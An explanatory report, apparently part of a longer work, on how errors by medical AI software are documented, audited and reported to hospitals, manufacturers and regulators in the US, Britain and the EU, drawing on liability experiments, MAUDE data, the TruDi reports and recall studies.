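Everyone at a morbidity and mortality meeting knows that the patient came to harm, so reviewers cannot be blinded to the outcome. This makes such meetings better for finding causes than for judging whether the original decision was reasonable.

### What the threat of a lawsuit does to the record

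An audit depends on clinicians recording when and why they overrode the AI. If the patient is harmed, a lawyer may want the same record.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. In one of its two cases, a patient was suing a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed.

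| What the participants learned about AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the case did not mention AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI had also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI had also missed it, and how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI had found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but she was judged most liable when she had contradicted an AI that was right. Nobody sues a radiologist for rejecting a false alarm, so juries never weigh her correct overrides against the wrong one. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that this discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI, which leads to unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients.

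The same group then tested whether the order of work matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who reported no bleed although the AI had correctly flagged the scan. About 75% sided with the patient when she had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when she had read it both before and after seeing the result. In the second version she both read the scan twice and formed her own view first, so either difference could explain the gap. Still, a first judgement recorded for the audit could also help the radiologist in court.

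Judgements of treatment decisions are less one-sided. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the American experiment in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. Participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed after her doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on her chemotherapy dose. They rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

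| AI's advice and doctor's response | US public (1,202) | German physicians (248) | German public (1,358) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.7 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.2 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 |

A doctor who rejected a standard dose departed from normal practice as well as from the AI's advice, so the second row doesn't isolate the effect of overriding the AI. Comparing that row with the third is more informative, because in both the patient received an unusual dose. American participants and German physicians judged the doctor less harshly when the AI had recommended the unusual dose, while the German public made no clear distinction. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, no group rated rejecting the advice as significantly less reasonable than accepting it. The average ratings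 were all above the midpoint of 4, so most people did not seem to consider the doctor reckless, even for rejecting standard advice.

The participants in these experiments read a short description instead of sitting through a trial, and none of the experiments measured what clinicians write down. But doctors who knew the results would probably not be eager to document their disagreements. Some might leave the reason for an override blank or, worse for an audit, record the AI's answer as their own first judgement.

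Hospitals can have the software log its version, its output and the times automatically, so that the record depends less on clinicians' willingness to document. Mui and colleagues note that in the United States, review material may have legal protection if the hospital conducts the review within a qualifying patient safety system. That protection doesn't cover the patient's original medical record. The only item the software can't supply is the reason for an override. A clinician can give that reason as a short clinical fact, such as "calcification, unchanged since 2023", which is useful to an auditor and easier to defend in court than a blank.

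## Reporting incidents to hospitals, manufacturers and regulators

A hospital that finds a software error through an audit can change its own practice, but hundreds of other hospitals may be running the same software. They will probably learn of the error only if somebody reports it. An incident report records an event that harmed or could have harmed a patient, and staff may send one to their hospital, the manufacturer or a regulator.

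### From the ward to other hospitals

In a hypothetical case, a patient needs liquid food through a tube that runs from the nose to the stomach. A chest X-ray should show whether the tube has gone into a lung. AI software reads the X-ray and reports that the tube is safe to use, although it is in the patient's right lung. A junior doctor agrees, and feeding begins.

1. An hour later the patient is coughing and short of oxygen. A second doctor reopens the X-ray, sees where the tube is and stops the feed. She also sees the software's result.
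2. She files a report in the hospital's incident system and mentions the software as well as the tube.
3. The hospital's safety team saves the X-ray, the output and the version number. It then checks other recent X-rays and finds two more misplaced tubes that the software had called safe, both since its last update.
4. The hospital tells the manufacturer, which runs all three X-rays through the old and new versions. Only the new version gets them wrong.
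5. The manufacturer reports the fault to the regulator. In some countries the hospital must report it too.
6. The manufacturer restores the old version. In the United States this could count as a recall, a term that includes corrections to a product that stays in use.
7. The manufacturer sends a safety notice to every hospital with the new version, and they recheck their recent X-rays.

An AI program that doesn't change between updates usually repeats an error when given the same image, so the manufacturer can work out which version is at fault without following the network's reasoning. To do this, it needs the image and the version number, and the hospital may lose track of both if nobody saves them before the next update.

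The rules on who must report a problem with a medical device differ between countries.

| | Who must report | Who may report | Manufacturer's deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Manufacturers, importers, and facilities such as hospitals and nursing homes | Clinicians and patients | 30 days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection |
| Great Britain | Manufacturers | Clinicians and patients, through the Yellow Card scheme | 15 days, or less for deaths and serious threats to public health |
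| European Union | Manufacturers, and in some countries hospitals and clinicians | Clinicians and patients elsewhere | 15 days, or less for deaths and serious threats to public health |

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that American manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. American hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions that hurt nobody, and doctors' offices have no such duty. In England, NHS staff also record safety incidents in a national database separate from the Yellow Card scheme.

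These duties cover only medical devices. If US law exempts decision support software from device regulation, the developer doesn't have to report the software's errors, however harmful they are.

### Why AI errors drop out on the way

The second doctor in the example happened to see the software's result. If she had looked only at the X-ray, she would probably have reported a misplaced tube and a colleague's misreading, and the hospital might have retrained the colleague and kept the faulty software.

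*AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, a protocol for a review of such reports, lists general reasons why problems with medical devices go unreported. Staff may not connect the event with the device, may not know how to report it, or may work where reporting is rare. The connection is especially easy to miss with AI, because a wrong output leaves no broken part and a clinician who accepted it is likely to see the mistake as her own.

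Errors that clinicians catch also tend to go unreported. Babic and colleagues imagine triage software that doctors find useless and ignore. The doctors have no reason to report it as faulty, so the manufacturer and regulator never hear about it. Something similar may have happened with the Epic Sepsis Model, since clinicians can dismiss a false alert in seconds but need much longer to fill in an incident report.

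A clinician who suspects a fault in the software may still have no malfunction to report. In an example from Babic and colleagues, a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out not to have it. This case alone doesn't show that anything is wrong, because the device gave that outcome a 20% chance. Poor calibration can be detected only by comparing many results with the true diagnoses, but each incident report describes one patient.

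The same problem arises with missed diagnoses. If software starts to miss 20 of every 100 ill patients instead of 10, nobody can tell which of the 20 are the extra ones, and the manufacturer can truthfully answer each report by saying that the software has always missed some patients.

Report forms can also leave out information. A form designed for pumps and scanners may have a field for a serial number but none for the software's version, its output or whether the clinician followed it. The US database sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths, so a report that a model performs worse for one group of patients does not clearly fit any category.

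Some harmful errors go unreported at each step, and these losses multiply. Suppose clinicians suspect the software in half of its harmful errors and report half of those, hospitals forward half of the reports, and manufacturers judge half of the forwarded reports reportable. The regulator then learns of only about six in every 100 harmful errors.

### What the US reports contain

The FDA publishes its device reports in the MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. Babic and colleagues started from the roughly 950 AI devices the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Their final dataset covered 823 devices and 943 reports from 2010 to 2023.

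Two products, bioMérieux's system for identifying microbes in laboratory samples and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the 943 reports (63%). In Babic and colleagues' breakdown, the four product types with the most reports account for 776 (82%), which contradicts their statement that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98%. The reports are still heavily concentrated, and most AI devices have none.

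A safe product can have many reports if many people use it or its manufacturer is unusually conscientious about reporting. A product with two reports from 1,000 uses has a reporting rate 100 times higher than one with 200 reports from ten million uses, but it looks far safer in MAUDE, which doesn't record how often devices are used. Even a small number of reports can reveal a serious problem. In two reports about a system that relays heart monitor alarms, for example, the system had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

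The most frequently reported products are also doubtful sources of evidence about AI. Approval documents for blood glucose meters generally do not indicate that the meters themselves use machine learning, although other software may analyse their readings. Some of DarioHealth's reports concerned user errors, such as using expired test strips.

A narrower set of 266 reports, from January 2015 to October 2021, covers only devices whose documents confirm they use machine learning. One mammography device accounts for 184 of the reports. Problems with capturing data, including machine parts that moved unexpectedly or broke, led to 82% of the events. Only 25 events, about 9%, came mainly from an algorithm that produced a wrong or inaccurate result.

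In 18 of the 266 events, the main problem was how people used the device. Ten of these harmed a patient (56%), compared with 33 of the 248 device problems (13%). The real difference may be smaller, because people have little reason to report their own misuse of a device when nobody gets hurt. Testing an algorithm would miss some of these errors. For example, five people who were having heart attacks got a reading of normal rhythm from a home heart monitor. The monitor could detect certain irregular rhythms but not heart attacks, so its reading could have been correct and still given false reassurance.

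Manufacturers filed 241 of the 266 reports, while hospitals and other facilities filed 11, so the people who saw the error rarely wrote the report the FDA received.

Many incident reports contain too little detail to show whether AI was involved. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (npj Digital Medicine, 2024), Handley and colleagues examined 429 reports about AI devices. They judged that 108 (25%) might have involved the AI and that 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to tell.

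Babic and colleagues found that reports on AI devices lacked basic details more often than reports on devices in general.

| Missing detail | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

Location matters because a model may work well in one hospital and badly in another, but the database nearly always lacks the location, whatever the device. The glucose monitor may explain part of the difference in the other rows, because members of the public use it at home and some did not respond when DarioHealth asked for more information.

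MAUDE's event labels can also be misleading. Both events labeled as deaths in this dataset involved glucose monitor users, and each report either stated that the device was not responsible or gave no indication that it was. Another event was labeled as an injury because HeartFlow's analysis of a patient's heart arteries missed a problem and the patient later needed urgent treatment. HeartFlow concluded that one of its analysts, rather than the software, had made the mistake. That distinction determines whether the remedy is a new model or better training for analysts.

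### The TruDi reports

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations, which take place close to the brain and major arteries. Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, describes the reports the FDA received about the system before and after that change.

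In the roughly three years before AI was added to the system, there were unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterward, there were at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. At least ten people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025, most allegedly because the system showed the wrong position for surgeons' instruments. According to the reports, fluid from around the brain leaked through one patient's nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

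The two stroke patients sued, alleging the AI contributed to their injuries. One suit claims Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it. Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to the injuries. Reuters could not verify the claims in the lawsuits.

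Reports rose from eight in three years, or fewer than three a year, to 100 in about four years, or about 25 a year. That increase is large enough to justify an investigation, but the reports can't establish what caused it. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, reports could have risen this much with no change in safety. Publicity may also have encouraged people to report, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one event.

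Even if TruDi did become less safe, the AI may not be the cause. According to Acclarent, the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a route between two points that the surgeon chooses. The alleged errors mostly concern the position of the instruments, which could also be wrong because the tracking equipment was faulty or staff matched the patient's head to the scan incorrectly. But the new software could still be at fault, because an update can break parts of a product that it wasn't meant to change.

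Investigators would need the number of operations performed with each version of the system, the system's logs from the operations that went wrong, and a record of which AI features the surgeon was using. They could then compare the position the system displayed with the site of the injury. Public incident databases typically contain none of these data.

Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. At least 115 of them, about 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. This count is too rough to estimate AI errors, because a reporter may mention software that has nothing to do with AI, or describe a wrong result without mentioning software.

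A manufacturer's investigation can reach a very different conclusion from the original incident reports. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's heart monitors, which use AI, had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and told Reuters that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to the way the data appeared on screen, but declined to explain fully what went wrong in each case. Medtronic has the data needed to determine what happened, but also has an interest in finding that its device worked correctly.

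### Recalls and missing clinical tests

A recall is stronger evidence of a fault than an incident report, because the manufacturer or regulator has decided something needs correcting. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 AI devices had 182 recalls between them. They counted each combination of recall number and device separately, so one fault could appear more than once. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls, and 43% of all recalls came within a year of the device's clearance.

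Nearly all these devices reached the market through the 510(k) pathway, which doesn't require a prospective test on patients. Devices without any reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, clearance year and medical specialty.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 devices in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* and found a similar difference in the raw figures.

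| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Adjusting for other features removed most of the difference. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the estimated risk of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, and the uncertainty around both figures was much larger than the gap between them. The hazard ratio for missing information was 1.39, with a 95% credible interval of 0.84 to 3.52. Ren and colleagues call this an increased likelihood of recall because they required only an 80% probability that the risk was higher, but the result is inconclusive by the usual standard.

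One likely reason for the change is that products combining software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. But Ren and colleagues may also have adjusted for too much, because they included problems that emerged after a device went on sale. If poor testing leads to recalls by letting such problems through, adjusting for those problems removes part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

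The two studies don't independently confirm each other, because both used the FDA's 2024 list of AI devices. They also disagree on how many devices had recalls (60 and 43). The link between recalls and missing validation is plausible, and a hospital has good reason to ask for clinical tests before it buys software. The evidence that such tests would have prevented the recalls is weaker.

Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE for reports and the websites of regulators in 18 European countries for field safety notices, in which manufacturers warn users about a problem and its correction. They found neither for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They may have missed reports or notices for some of these devices because product names did not match. For the others, the manufacturer or regulator must have learned about the fault in another way, perhaps from internal tests or a customer's complaint.

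### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets rules for high-risk AI that apply on top of existing medical device law. As the law firm Taylor Wessing explains, AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. This covers most diagnostic software.

Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Hospitals, as deployers, must assign this oversight to competent staff, follow the instructions for use and monitor the system. If hospitals have reason to think the system poses a risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

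These duties give clinicians the authority to reject an output, but the Pakistani trial suggests that they can't make clinicians recognise a wrong one. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but that minimum is too short for a review of interval cancers.

The Act has its own system for reporting serious incidents. The law firm Freshfields lists four outcomes that make an incident serious: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Providers normally have up to 15 days to report, or 10 after a death.

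However, most clinical errors in medical devices won't enter this system. Under the AI Act, providers of AI in medical devices need to report only breaches of fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*, which reproduces the Act as amended in July 2026. In the feeding tube example, the manufacturer would report the patient's injury under device law. It might also have to report under the AI Act if the software failed mainly on patients of one ethnic group, because that could amount to unlawful discrimination. One patient's injury would be unlikely to reveal this, so somebody would first have to compare error rates between groups.

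European device law addresses errors that look normal one at a time. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in incidents that aren't serious individually but could change the balance of benefit and risk. They can detect an increase only if hospitals report such incidents to them.

Draft guidance on the AI Act interprets a hospital's duty to inform the provider "immediately" as within 24 hours (Taylor Wessing, 2025). Freshfields adds that if the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, its reporting duties pass to the hospital. After a report, the provider must investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the search for causes. This would prevent a manufacturer from quietly replacing a faulty version and leaving investigators with nothing to test.

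The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed these rules, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The high-risk duties for AI in medical devices now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Those for stand-alone high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027. Stand-alone systems include software that classifies emergency calls, like the Copenhagen system, unless it falls under the rules for medical devices. In the meantime, device law applies, including its duty to report serious incidents.

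Manufacturers object to having to follow both the AI Act and device law. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) says the trade association wanted a single route through device law, and notes that industrial AI got an exemption while medical devices did not. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) partly addresses this objection by letting the Commission limit duties under the Act where device law already provides equivalent protection. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed revising device law to make it the main framework for medical AI, so the division of duties may change again before 2028.

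### Changes in Britain and the United States

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but its rules for medical AI are also changing. In September, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published an expert commission's report, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October and promised legislative reform and stronger checks on products after they go on sale.

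Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) lists a culture of safety and reporting among the MHRA's priorities for the following year. The response did not change the law immediately, so the existing reporting routes remain in place for now.

The US FDA may now have less capacity to investigate incident reports. Current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one specialist unit were laid off or left in early 2025, and that some reviewers' workload has nearly doubled. A government spokesman said that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to other products and is still recruiting. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that in October 2026 US and UK officials discussed rules better suited to generative AI, but such rules are still in development.

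### Proposals for reporting AI incidents

A 2023 US executive order called for a common way to identify clinical errors caused by AI and a central place to record them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A dedicated reporting system could use forms that record the software's version, its output and what the clinician did, and its staff could learn to recognise the same fault in reports from different hospitals.

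With a separate reporting system for AI incidents, clinicians would have to decide whether AI was involved before they knew where to send a report, and they often cannot tell. A doctor who thought a colleague had misread an X-ray would use the ordinary form, and the case would never reach the AI reporting system. Hospitals would also have to fill in another form in addition to their own and the regulator's.

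Adding a few questions to existing forms would avoid much of this. These could cover whether any software had given a result about the patient, what the result was, and whether the clinician had followed it. The reporter could answer them without deciding what caused the harm. The hospital's computer system could fill in the version number and the time, much as Mui and colleagues leave technical details to investigators in their hospital reviews. The extra questions would be irrelevant to most incidents, such as falls, so the form should show them only when software was in use or the reporter isn't sure whether it was.

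More complete forms still wouldn't reveal a gradual decline in performance. Babic and colleagues therefore propose that manufacturers report every three months on significant changes to the training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use the device. The reports would also cover known changes in the patient population and tests of whether similar patients get similar results. Regulators could learn of a problem this way even if no single patient's case counted as an incident.

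The proposal depends on manufacturers knowing about the changes. A hospital may buy a new scanner or start treating older patients without telling the manufacturer, and Babic and colleagues concede that some changes will go unnoticed. They also accept that "substantial" is vague and suggest that manufacturers report too much rather than too little, which could make important changes hard to find among trivial ones. Since manufacturers would be reporting on their own products, regulators would also need a way to check the results, such as figures from hospitals or a registry.

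Babic and colleagues also want deaths and serious injuries to be independently investigated before anyone files a report. This would prevent mistakes like those involving the two deaths in the glucose monitor data, but it could delay a warning while other patients remain at risk. The EU AI Act has a better solution, which lets a provider submit an incomplete report first and complete it later. Regulators could mark the cause as unknown until the investigation ends, which would make it harder to mistake an allegation for a finding.

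They also suggest a label, like the nutrition label on food, that describes the patients a model was trained and tested on. A doctor could then see that her patient differs from them and report a wrong result as a possible sign of a wider problem. The label can alert her to possible drift, but it can't show that drift has happened.

Incident reports are more useful for harm, near misses and unexpected failures, including those a clinician caught in time, than for ordinary errors, which hospitals and registries can count through monitoring. Requiring hospitals to report every wrong output would be a mistake. In the screening example, software with good accuracy produces 505 errors per 10,000 people, nearly all of them false alarms that a further test would resolve. A regulator that received 505 reports for every 10,000 people screened would be unlikely to notice the one about a faulty update.
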